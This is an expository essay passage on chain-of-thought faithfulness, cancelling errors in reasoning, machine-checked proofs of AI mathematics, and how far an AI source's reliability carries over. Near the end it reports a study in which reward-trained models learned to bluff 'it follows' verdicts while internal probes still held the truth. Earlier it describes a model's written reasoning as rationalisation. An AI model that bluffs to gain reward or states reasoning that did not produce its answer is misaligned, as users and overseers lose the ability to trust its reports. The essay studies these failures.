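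Ye and colleagues found that dependence varies a lot between models and tasks. They used three small models, with a hundred examples per task:

| Model | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96 | 84 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61 | −52 |

The figures are average NLDD scores. The logic puzzles use rules about invented creatures, such as "every wumpus is a zumpus". Gemma got 99% of them right and was more confident of the correct answer when the reasoning was damaged. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that Gemma's written reasoning was a rationalisation. On a third task, matching brackets, no model had an average NLDD score above 13.

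They also report a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption does the most damage. They say it usually comes 70–85% of the way through a chain, and that later steps contribute little or even get in the way. Their own results vary more than this, with horizons from step 5 of 8 to the last step. On the logic puzzles, the horizon is the last step for two of the three models, so the claim about later steps can't apply there.

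Removing the later steps also makes the results harder to interpret. If corrupting step 3 does a lot of damage, this may be because steps 4 to 8 are missing. If corrupting step 6 does little, the first five steps may have been enough to reach the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and suggest replacing the step while keeping the rest of the chain.

### A test for commercial models

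Outsiders can't see the output numbers of most commercial models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, therefore looked only at the answers of 16 models. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time, showed the model the question again with the remaining sentences, and counted how often the answer changed. They also tried the question with a single sentence, to see how often this was enough to bring back the original answer. Here are some of the results, in per cent:

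| Model | Film reviews: deletion changed the answer | Film reviews: one sentence was enough | Arithmetic: deletion changed the answer | Arithmetic: one sentence was enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

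Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models' answers do not depend on the reasoning they state. They say the exceptions are models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

The figures for o4-mini are hard to believe. The models had to say whether a film review was positive or negative, so guessing would match a model's earlier answer about half the time. Shown the review and one sentence of its own reasoning, o4-mini repeated its earlier answer 1.6% of the time. Many of its replies probably contained no answer that the researchers' program could read, and an unreadable reply would count as a changed answer. This kind of error had already happened once in the same study, where Claude's figure for sorting news stories fell from 73% to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty fixed the program that picks out answers.

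Their explanation in terms of training is shaky too. They class the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok-4 as trained without reinforcement learning, which fits its low scores. But xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model, and they admit that they classified it by its behaviour, so Grok-4 can't be evidence for the explanation.

The low rates of changed answers seem more reliable, because unreadable replies would have raised them. On 486 medical questions, deleting a sentence of Claude's reasoning changed its answer 1.7% of the time. But Claude could still see the question, so this shows only that it could reach the same answer from the question and the remaining sentences.

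### Answers that build up as the model writes

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave large language models (LLMs) small algebra problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", which the models solved line by line in a written chain of thought (CoT) with nearly perfect accuracy. If a model had already worked out A while reading the problem, its answer would not have depended on those written steps.

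The researchers looked for the answer with linear probes, the simple formulas that Liu and colleagues used to read forces off a network that predicts orbits. They fitted a separate probe for each text position and network layer on 10,000 problems, then tested the probes on 2,000 others. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the working began got A right 18% of the time and B 50%. During the working, the best probes got A right 97% of the time and B 100%. The same pattern appeared in nine models with between 3 and 34 billion parameters. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't need, no probe read its value correctly more than 44% of the time, so the model apparently didn't compute it.

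A probe can find a quantity that a network doesn't use. On the bracket-matching task, Ye and colleagues could read the depth of the brackets off Gemma's internal numbers 82% of the time, although Gemma got none of the answers right. So besides probing, Kudo and colleagues changed models' internal numbers to see whether the answers changed. Once a model had finished its working, changing the numbers for the working could change its final answer, but changing those for the problem could not. Each step depended on the one before it, and the answer depended mostly on the last part of the working.

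In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found the same build-up in ordinary word problems without using probes. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write out reasoning for 200 GSM8K problems, stopped it after each step and asked for the answer. The model was right 1.5% of the time before any reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the complete chain.

### Why the studies disagree

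The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Zhao and colleagues report the share of steps that matter, whereas Kudo and colleagues ask whether the answer came from the chain. An answer that depended on only five of a chain's forty steps would fit both results. The reasoning models' long chains also contain many restatements and double checks, while the algebra models copied a compact format from three worked examples.

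How much an answer depends on the stated reasoning also varies with the problem. Basu and Chakraborty wrote their own short reviews to test this. When a review had one obvious clue, deleting a sentence of the reasoning changed Claude's answer 3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2's 8%. When the clues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", it changed their answers 35% and 28% of the time. A model can judge an obvious review without written reasoning, but the 7-billion-parameter model in Kudo and colleagues' study needed its written steps to do the algebra. A figure for how much a model depends on its reasoning therefore means little unless we also know how hard the problems were for that model.

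Kudo and colleagues followed models as they wrote out their working, whereas people who corrupt a step usually give the model a finished text. This difference matters because a model may need to write a step to reach the answer but no longer need that step once the answer is on the page.

### When the chain already states the answer

Garcia shows how badly this can mislead. In a test modelled on Lanham's, Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B correct chains of reasoning for school arithmetic problems and corrupted a third of each chain at a time. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower the model's accuracy, but corrupting the last third cut it from 97% to 21%, which suggests that the answers depended on the last steps.

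But every chain ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", and the corruption changed that line too. When Garcia removed the line and kept all the reasoning, corrupting the last third only cut accuracy from 96% to 92%. In another set of problems, the opening steps defined the quantities and the chains never stated the answer. There, corrupting the first third reduced accuracy the most, from 80% to 3% for a model called Phi-3-mini.

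Garcia then varied the reasoning and the final line separately. Qwen 2.5-3B got this share of 300 problems right in each case:

| | Final line right | Final line wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct | 100% | 40% |
| Reasoning corrupted | 95% | 2% |

When the last line of the reasoning was right, the model's accuracy hardly depended on whether the earlier steps were sound. If the earlier steps were sound but the last line was wrong, it answered correctly less than half the time. It did no better with reasoning it had written itself.

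The effect seems to shrink in larger models. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong final line every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B 1% of the time. The smaller models got a more forceful version of the wrong line, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the milder version 59% of the time. Garcia tested nothing larger than 32 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the biggest models in the other studies.

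It may still explain some of their decorative steps. The model checked cot *x* after writing it, and if a model copies its answer from the line above, damaging the check will not change that answer. Zhao and colleagues partly allow for this by also altering the earlier numbers, but cot *x* contains no number to alter.

A capable model may also correct an error that a researcher inserts, such as 18.2 in place of 16.2 in the rail multiplication. The answer then stays the same, so the researcher marks the step as unused, although the model had to process it to find the error. Larger models probably make these corrections more often, so they would look less dependent on their reasoning than they are.

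### Two routes to the same answer

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two ways a step can contribute to an answer. An "and" step works together with the earlier steps, and the answer fails without it. An "or" step is enough by itself, but so are the earlier steps. The assistant's check on the rail is an "or" step, because the check and the multiplication each give 16.2 without the other.

On school arithmetic, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was 55 percentage points higher when it reasoned in writing than when it answered directly, so the chain as a whole clearly mattered. Yet deleting any one sentence changed its answer less than 4% of the time. A researcher who only deleted sentences one at a time would call nearly all of them idle and miss the chain's effect on accuracy.

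Redundancy could explain even the lowest scores, though Basu and Chakraborty argue that it can't. They say that if a model has *k* independent routes to its answer, deleting a step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, so GPT-5.4's score of 0.1% would imply an absurd thousand routes to a verdict on a film review. But a deletion changes the answer only if no working route is left. Two complete routes are enough to bring the score down to zero, and the model always has the review itself as one of them.

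Lyons's complaint about Psillos's replacement test applies here too, because a replaceable step may still have been used. Zhao and colleagues try to address this with their second measurement, which disables the earlier steps and tests whether the step can still lead to the answer. But they can't disable the question. If the model can solve the problem directly from the question, the answer may survive every alteration to the text, in which case a step that the model did use will score zero. They describe their method as a probe that won't capture every causal path.

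### How much credit dependence brings

Suppose a step in an assistant's reasoning has a 0.8 chance of being true, and we then find that the answer is right. If the answer depended on the step, suppose it had a 0.95 chance of being right if the step was true and 0.2 if it was false. If the step had an independent substitute, also with a 0.8 chance of being true, suppose the answer had a 0.95 chance of being right if at least one of the two was true and 0.2 if neither was. If the answer ignored the step, its chance of being right was the same whether the step was true or false.

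| How the answer used the step | Chance that the step is true, before | After a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Depended on it | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Used it, but a substitute was available | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Ignored it | 0.80 | 0.80 |

So a deletion test can be wrong about whether the model used an "or" step and still be roughly right about how much credit the step deserves, because a right answer is little evidence for a step that could have been false without changing the answer. The same was true of Psillos's test, where a posit gained less support from a theory's success if it had a good rival.

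The zero in the last row applies only to the credit that a step gets through the model's reasoning. The user's measurement still supports the expansion rate, whether or not the network used it, because the user can multiply the rate by the length and the temperature rise and get 16.2. Dependence matters more for steps that the user can't connect to the answer in this way. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's examples, a man has livedo (a mottled discolouration of the skin) and kidney failure two weeks after doctors passed a tube into his heart. The model's reasoning includes the claim that his raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, suggests an embolic or allergic process. The model's diagnosis is cholesterol embolisation, and deleting the claim would almost never change it. A doctor who later confirms the diagnosis learns almost nothing from the model's success about whether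 the model is right about eosinophils.

If the diagnosis had changed, the claim would have earned some credit, but the test wouldn't have shown that it was true. To find out whether a raised eosinophil count points to an embolism, the doctor has to look at evidence about eosinophils. A corruption test detects dependence by inserting a falsehood and checking whether the answer changes to match. Qwen 2.5-7B's answers depended completely on the final lines that Garcia had falsified. Models that depend more on their reasoning may even be easier to mislead. Among the 11 models for which Basu and Chakraborty had the data, those with more step dependence agreed somewhat more often with wrong answers the researchers suggested, though the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance.

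## Correct answers reached through false steps

A corruption test can show that an answer depended on a step, but the step may be false even if the answer is right. A valid argument with true premises must have a true conclusion, but a valid argument can also reach a true conclusion from false premises. For example, "Whales are fish, and all fish are mammals, so whales are mammals" is valid and its conclusion is true, but both premises are false.

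Suppose the assistant had misread the rail's starting temperature as −1 °C instead of −10 °C, giving a rise of 36 degrees, and had also assumed that steel lengthens by 15 millionths per degree. It would have calculated 30,000 × 36 × 0.000015 = 16.2. The two errors cancel, because the temperature rise is a fifth too small and the rate a quarter too big, and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The user's measurement would have matched the result of this calculation just as well as the result of the correct one.

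### Tests that expose cancelling errors

The user could try other rails. Say the assistant keeps making the same two mistakes, but knows the correct rate for aluminium, about 23 millionths per degree:

| Rail | Temperatures (°C) | Actual expansion (mm) | Assistant's answer (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m, steel | −10 to 35 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 20 m, steel | −10 to 35 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 30 m, steel | −10 to 5 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
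| 30 m, steel | 0 to 35 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| 30 m, aluminium | −10 to 35 | 31.1 | 24.8 |

Measuring more rails of different lengths doesn't reveal the errors, because the length multiplies the right and the wrong calculation alike. Changing the temperatures or the metal alters one error without altering the other, so they stop cancelling. As with changing the length, physicists could check Sommerfeld's formula against both hydrogen and ionised helium without finding anything wrong with his orbits.

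Suppose the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant's rate and temperature rise are both right, and that wrong values would still give the right answer 10% of the time. The first success raises the chance that both are right to 91%. A success with a 20 m rail leaves it at 91%, because errors that cancelled for one length will cancel for every other. If errors that cancelled once have only a 10% chance of cancelling again at new temperatures, a success there raises it to 99%. Further successes therefore add almost no support unless the tests differ in ways that could stop the errors from cancelling.

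Some premises that look wrong would pass every test because they are correct in another unit. On the Réaumur thermometer, once common in Europe, water freezes at 0 and boils at 80, so a Celsius degree is 0.8 of a Réaumur degree. The rail does warm by 36 Réaumur degrees, and steel does lengthen by 15 millionths of its length for each one. Somebody who wrote down those two numbers and meant Réaumur would be right about every rail. Varied tests also wouldn't expose the caloric theorist's false belief that heat is a fluid, because they catch errors only in the premises that the calculation uses.

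### How often a right answer comes with bad reasoning

Two unrelated arithmetic errors seldom cancel, so a model that reaches a right answer through bad reasoning is more likely to have guessed well. A model that has worked out 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 may notice that the results are all squares and conclude that the first n odd numbers add up to n². This is true, but three cases don't prove it. Generalizing from a few cases could also lead the model to conclude that n² + n + 41 is always prime, which holds for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where the result is 41 × 41.

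In an early count, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people look for mistaken steps in school arithmetic solutions that ended in the right answer. They reported in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that the share with at least one mistake had fallen from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%, but the two figures come from different models. The 14.0% comes from Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and worked from a few examples. The 3.4% comes from a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model that had also trained on solutions written by people.

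One version of the DeepMind model, trained only to reach right final answers, got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and 19.8% of its right answers contained a mistaken step. Another version, trained to imitate solutions written by people, got 22.3% wrong, and 11.4% of its right answers contained a mistaken step. Marking only the final answers would have shown little difference between the two. The raters also disagreed a good deal. The best model's rate of mistaken steps among right answers was 3.4%, but it would be 0% if both raters had to find a mistake and 6.8% if one was enough.

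Results were much worse on Olympiad problems. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason by being rewarded for right answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience read the models' solutions to 146 problems that have a definite answer, and passed a solution only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

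| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answer | Sound reasoning | Sound reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 41.9% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, an online collection | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 39.7% | 49.6% |

The last two columns measure how much a right answer raises the chance that the reasoning as a whole is sound. If one of these solutions was picked at random, it had a 40% chance of being sound, or 50% if its answer was right. On the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a right answer made no difference, since all 13 right answers came with faulty reasoning.

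These figures mean that a reader couldn't rely on the argument given for a right answer. Fewer than half of the right answers may have come from false steps, though, because the graders also counted a true step as a failure if it had no justification.

Models have since become much better at complete arguments. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof posed ten research questions that mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to be in any training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI models solved more than half of them, with varying amounts of human help. Each question gave the statement and asked for a proof, so a model could not succeed by guessing. But proofs are harder to mark than numerical answers, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish here without expert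 review.

Despite this improvement, models still reach true conclusions through flawed arguments. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking program called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, all of which claimed progress on a central problem. OpenAI's reviewers had missed the mistakes and outside experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. Eleven preprints on famous problems are not comparable with 146 competition answers, so the two results don't show a trend. On olympiad problems, the rate of unsound reasoning has probably fallen a lot since early 2025. In research mathematics, an expert who finds that a model's theorem is true still has good reason to check its proof.

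### Checking answers and checking steps

When the correct answer is known, a program can easily check a solution's final answer by comparing two numbers. Checking the steps takes a reader who can follow them, but it gives much more information about which steps deserve credit. Uesato and colleagues asked raters to mark the first major mistake in each solution, then labelled every earlier step correct and everything from the mistake onwards incorrect. The first mistake is the useful one to find because later steps may follow correctly from a false line and still be worthless.

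A model trained only on whether final answers are right can learn something about whether the steps are right, at least on easy problems. Uesato and colleagues trained a model in this way to score solutions, and its scores agreed better with human labels for the steps than with the labels it had trained on. When they used it to choose among 96 attempts by a model trained to imitate people's solutions, the share of right answers with mistaken steps fell from 11.4% to 4.4%. A scorer trained on labels for individual steps reached 3.5%, but with 200 solutions per model, the difference between the two scorers is not meaningful. They warned that the result might be specific to school arithmetic, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so the two kinds of label nearly coincide. On olympiad problems, a model can often guess the answer.

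Automatic checkers do better if they go through a solution one step at a time. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of using the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to spot flawed solutions:

- When it judged whole solutions, it scored 75.9% on F1, a measure that combines the share of flawed solutions a checker catches with the share of its accusations that are right.
- When it judged each step separately and failed the solution if any step failed, it scored 83.4%.

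This score counts a flawed solution as caught even if the checker blamed a sound step, so it doesn't show how often the checker found the first error. Checking each step also increases false alarms. A checker that wrongly rejects one sound step in a hundred will reject about a third of sound forty-step solutions.

According to *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), an automatic grader called ProofGrader scored proofs more than one point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than one point too low in 12.2%. When a whole proof rested on a false claim, it tended to treat the error as a missing justification and give partial credit. It also overrated proofs that used advanced techniques without checking that the conditions for using them were met.

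A grader becomes less reliable if the solver can keep revising until it passes. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes graders that came to accept deeply flawed proofs almost completely after several rounds of feedback. This is probably because each round removes the errors the grader can detect and leaves the ones it can't, so repeating the same kind of check is unlikely to reveal the remaining errors.

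An early draft of a paper on the Manin constant, a number attached to certain curves, passed twelve separate rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were among the strongest models available. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places. The checking method apparently mattered more here than the strength of the model. Still, we can't tell from a few chosen successes how many errors OSVerify misses or how often it objects to a sound step.

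### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Mathematicians can avoid depending on a fallible reader by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean requires every step in full detail, and a small program checks that each follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. If the proof passes, the formal statement is a theorem, unless the checking program has a bug.

Formal proof checking probably gives the clearest division of credit, because a passing check supports only the claim that the formal statement has been proved. It doesn't support the claim that the formal statement means the same as the English sentence in the paper, the English proof, or what the paper says about the theorem's novelty and importance.

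A formal proof can differ from the English proof it is meant to translate, and the difference is easy to overlook. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately false proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that neither factor is ever negative. But x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1, and the factorisation is also wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write their argument as a Lean proof, it returned one that used the correct factorisation, and that proof passed.

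The theorem was true and its Lean proof was sound, but anyone who took the passing check as support for the original argument would have believed a false factorisation. Bastounis and colleagues explain why such cases should be common. An AI system that translates a proof keeps revising its Lean code until the code passes, and uses the English proof only as a guide. If the English proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from that proof.

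They then looked at OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI published a paper with Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function's first m derivatives (its rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on) by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the code needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. The paper and the code also give different bounds on the fluid's pressure and different arguments for them.

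Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. According to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. In that case, the theorem deserves belief, but the lemma in the paper does not yet. A mathematician who needed the m + 4 version for another problem would have to check it by hand.

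Formal statements also fail to match the English ones fairly often. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading journal. After people had translated the statements into Lean and reviewed them, three rounds of AI audits found translation mistakes in 11. For another seven, the translation was faithful but the published theorem was false as written, mostly because the paper had left out a trivial assumption. The maintainers of a larger collection, FormalConjectures, had merged 511 corrections to mistranslated statements by 2 October 2026, when it held 3,604 statements. One statement may need several corrections, so these figures don't give an error rate.

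Comparing two statements is much less work than checking a proof, because the reader has to understand only a few definitions and one claim, and can ignore thousands of lines of proof. Lean still requires human judgement, but only for a part small enough for several people to check independently.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI had formalised the proofs in an earlier batch, described in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and had taken responsibility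 for their correctness.

OpenAI made its first corrections within a day of the release, withdrawing three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

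The three withdrawn papers show why agreement between results is sometimes weak evidence for the method behind them. If three theorems fit together but rely on the same construction, an error in it would undermine all three, so the second and third add hardly any evidence to the first.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and fixing an outdated citation (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Where OpenAI repaired a proof without changing the theorem, the conclusion again survived a faulty argument. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that repairs on this scale are normal in research mathematics.

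The Lean proofs again raised the question of whether the formal statements matched the original problems. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which examines 38 of the families, warns that the results it labels as formalised are not all fully verified. It also says that some results adapt earlier work and need to credit their sources more closely, a problem no proof checker would detect.

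The 42% with Lean proofs are some evidence for the other 58%, since the same model wrote both, but the two groups may differ. A formalisation attempt is more likely to fail if the proof is wrong, so the results without Lean proofs may include more than their share of mistakes. They may also just be in areas that Lean's libraries don't cover well. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but that some of the unformalised proofs would have errors, possibly serious ones.

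Specialists have carefully checked at least one of the most important results, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis that the model claimed to have proved. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. The zeros that matter lie in a strip, and the full hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. The new theorem is that if we divide the strip lengthwise into eight equal lanes, the two outer lanes contain no zeros. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. They generally agree that it is correct, according to Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026). The argument itself deserves belief in this case because people have followed it.

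The release also claimed a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. In late November, *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's summary of a Financial Times article, reported that nobody had yet verified it. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. If he builds on the result before somebody checks the proof, his theorems will depend on it as the two withdrawn papers depended on the third.

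In a later, contrasting case, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he released 17 million lines of Lean and no paper in English, and independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code and confirmed that every step was valid. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, so many people can check that the code proves the right thing. There is no English argument that could turn out to be false, but there is also no explanation yet of why the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians expect to spend months looking for one in the code.

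## Background claims and other assertions made alongside a correct answer

The assistant's calculation did not depend on its remark about early railways, so the calculation does not support the remark. But the user might reason that an assistant that is right about rails probably knows something about railways too.

A correct answer can support a further claim in two ways. Either the claim was a premise of the answer, or the answer is evidence that its source is reliable, which is some reason to believe the source's other claims.

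A theory can gain support only through its premises, because it doesn't make new assertions as a person does. Fresnel continued to publish, and physicists who had seen the bright spot had reason to take his next paper more seriously. People and AI assistants can gain support both through their premises and through their past record, though a good record in one subject may be weak evidence in another. Newton's success in physics, for example, may have given little reason to trust his dating of the voyage of the Argonauts to 937 BC.

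### Ten correct answers

Suppose a user thinks an assistant answers some kind of question correctly either 95% or 60% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. For this user, the assistant's next claim of that kind has a 0.78 chance of being true. The user then checks ten answers and all are right. An assistant with the 95% rate would get all ten right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and one with the 60% rate would do so with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.006. The chance that the assistant has the 95% rate therefore rises to 0.99.

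| Answers checked | Chance that it is the 95% assistant | Next claim of the same kind | Next claim of another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1 right | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 10 right | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 10 right, 1 wrong | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The last column might cover a claim about railway history. It assumes a 30% chance that the assistant is as reliable on that subject as on the questions the user checked. Otherwise the assistant's record doesn't show how reliable it is on history, and the figure stays at 0.78. After ten right answers, this gives 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.78 = 0.83.

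A hundred right answers about expansion would still leave that figure at 0.83, because they don't change the 30%. Two right answers about railway history, with no other record, would raise it to 0.85. Anyone who wants to rely on the assistant's historical claims should therefore ask it a few historical questions with known answers.

The example also assumes that the ten questions were of ordinary difficulty. If they were so easy that the worse assistant would get each one right 90% of the time, ten right answers would raise the chance of having the better assistant only to 0.63. This matters because the answers people can check are often the easy ones.

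### Trusting experts one cannot follow

Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice can decide which experts to trust when the novice can't judge their arguments. One of his answers was to look at their track records. A novice can't assess an astronomer's calculations, but can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. If the astronomer's predictions keep coming true, the novice has good reason to believe that the astronomer knows a great deal that novices don't.

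A strong argument for trusting a successful source as a whole is that nobody can check more than a little of what they believe, and a novice usually can't tell which premises an expert's prediction used. If success supported only those premises, the novice could learn almost nothing from a perfect record. It would also be odd for someone to be right about many difficult and varied questions without knowing much of the background.

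Some philosophers deny that an AI system can give testimony at all, because it has no beliefs or intention to communicate. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google, holds that a system that reliably tracks the truth can give justified outputs without understanding it. The arithmetic above requires only this reliability.

The case for believing only the claims used to reach a correct answer is also strong. Babylonian astronomers learned to predict lunar eclipses from long records, and they also believed that an eclipse could foretell the death of a king. A novice who saw the eclipses arrive on time and therefore trusted the omens would have made a bad mistake, because success at predicting eclipses was no evidence that the astronomers could predict deaths.

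Goldman would not have trusted the omens either, since he treats expertise as limited to a subject. But that leaves open where a subject ends, which is what the two sides disagree about. In the arithmetic, crediting the whole source means setting the chance of carry-over near 1, while crediting only what was used means setting it at 0. Neither figure is right for every kind of claim.

Extra claims can be evidence about how reliable the source is. In Bovens and Hartmann's (2003) model, a hearer can judge a witness's reliability from the reports, without a separate track record. A reliable witness reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random, so an implausible report makes the witness look less reliable. If the assistant had added that steel melts at 100 °C, the user would have had reason to doubt the 16.2 mm figure before measuring anything.

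They also explain why an unlikely story can sometimes be more believable than a likely one. *Testimony* (2003) considers several independent witnesses who agree. Suppose each witness has a 0.5 chance of knowing who committed a crime, and otherwise names one of the suspects at random:

| Number of suspects | One witness names a suspect | Two witnesses name the same suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
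| 100 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

The figures are the chances that the suspect is guilty. With a hundred suspects, two witnesses who were guessing would hardly ever pick the same one, so their agreement is strong evidence that they know who is guilty. Figures like these depend on the model, and Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) found in *Formal models of source reliability* that rival models behave differently.

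If two AI assistants make the same unusual claim about railway history, their agreement may be weak evidence for it, because they have probably learned from much of the same text and may both be repeating one mistaken web page. Goldman made a similar point about a guru's followers, whose agreement adds no support to the guru's opinion if they would have repeated any opinion the guru held.

### What makes reliability carry over

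An assistant's reliability on one claim is likely to carry over to another when the same knowledge and method produce both. If it looks up the expansion rate in an engineering table but recalls the railway history, its accuracy on one is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other. Many developers also train models by rewarding answers that a program can check, which may not improve the answers that no program can check.

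It may even make them worse. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) consider a model that has to say whether a program is correct. A test can confirm the answer "buggy" if the model gives an input on which the program fails, but no test can confirm "correct". Rewarding an unconfirmed "correct" therefore also rewards the model for bluffing when it can't find the bug.

Suppose a model gets a reward of *b* for a bluff and *r* for a confirmed bug, and its attempts to show a bug succeed with probability *p*. Bluffing has the higher expected reward when *b* is greater than *pr*. One model succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be about 1.36 times the reward for a bluff to make honesty worthwhile.

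In the main experiments, the model solved logic puzzles by judging whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules. The experiments rewarded it for saying "it follows" even without a valid proof. No run ended in bluffing if honesty earned more reward at the start. Most runs did if bluffing earned more, though a few where its advantage was small recovered because the model got better at honest answers in time.

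The models that learned to bluff gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the puzzles where the conclusion didn't follow, but they still said "it follows" on at least 97.5% of the puzzles where it did. A user who checked only the second kind of puzzle would have found the model nearly perfect and been badly wrong about its other verdicts. In one set of these runs, a linear probe fitted before the training could still read the truth from the model's activations, so the information was still there even though the verdicts no longer reflected it.

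The models were small, and Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unproved verdicts, so the experiments show what such training can do but not how often it happens. *TruthRL* (2025) gives some evidence the other way, since rewarding outcomes alone also improved the model's reasoning, while adding a separate reward for reasoning sometimes made the outcomes worse.

### Does accuracy in one subject predict accuracy in another?

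Within one kind of task, a model's performance on some questions predicts its performance on others quite well. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated the abilities of 41 models from one mathematics benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and used them to predict which questions the models would get right on another. The average AUC was between 0.77 and 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

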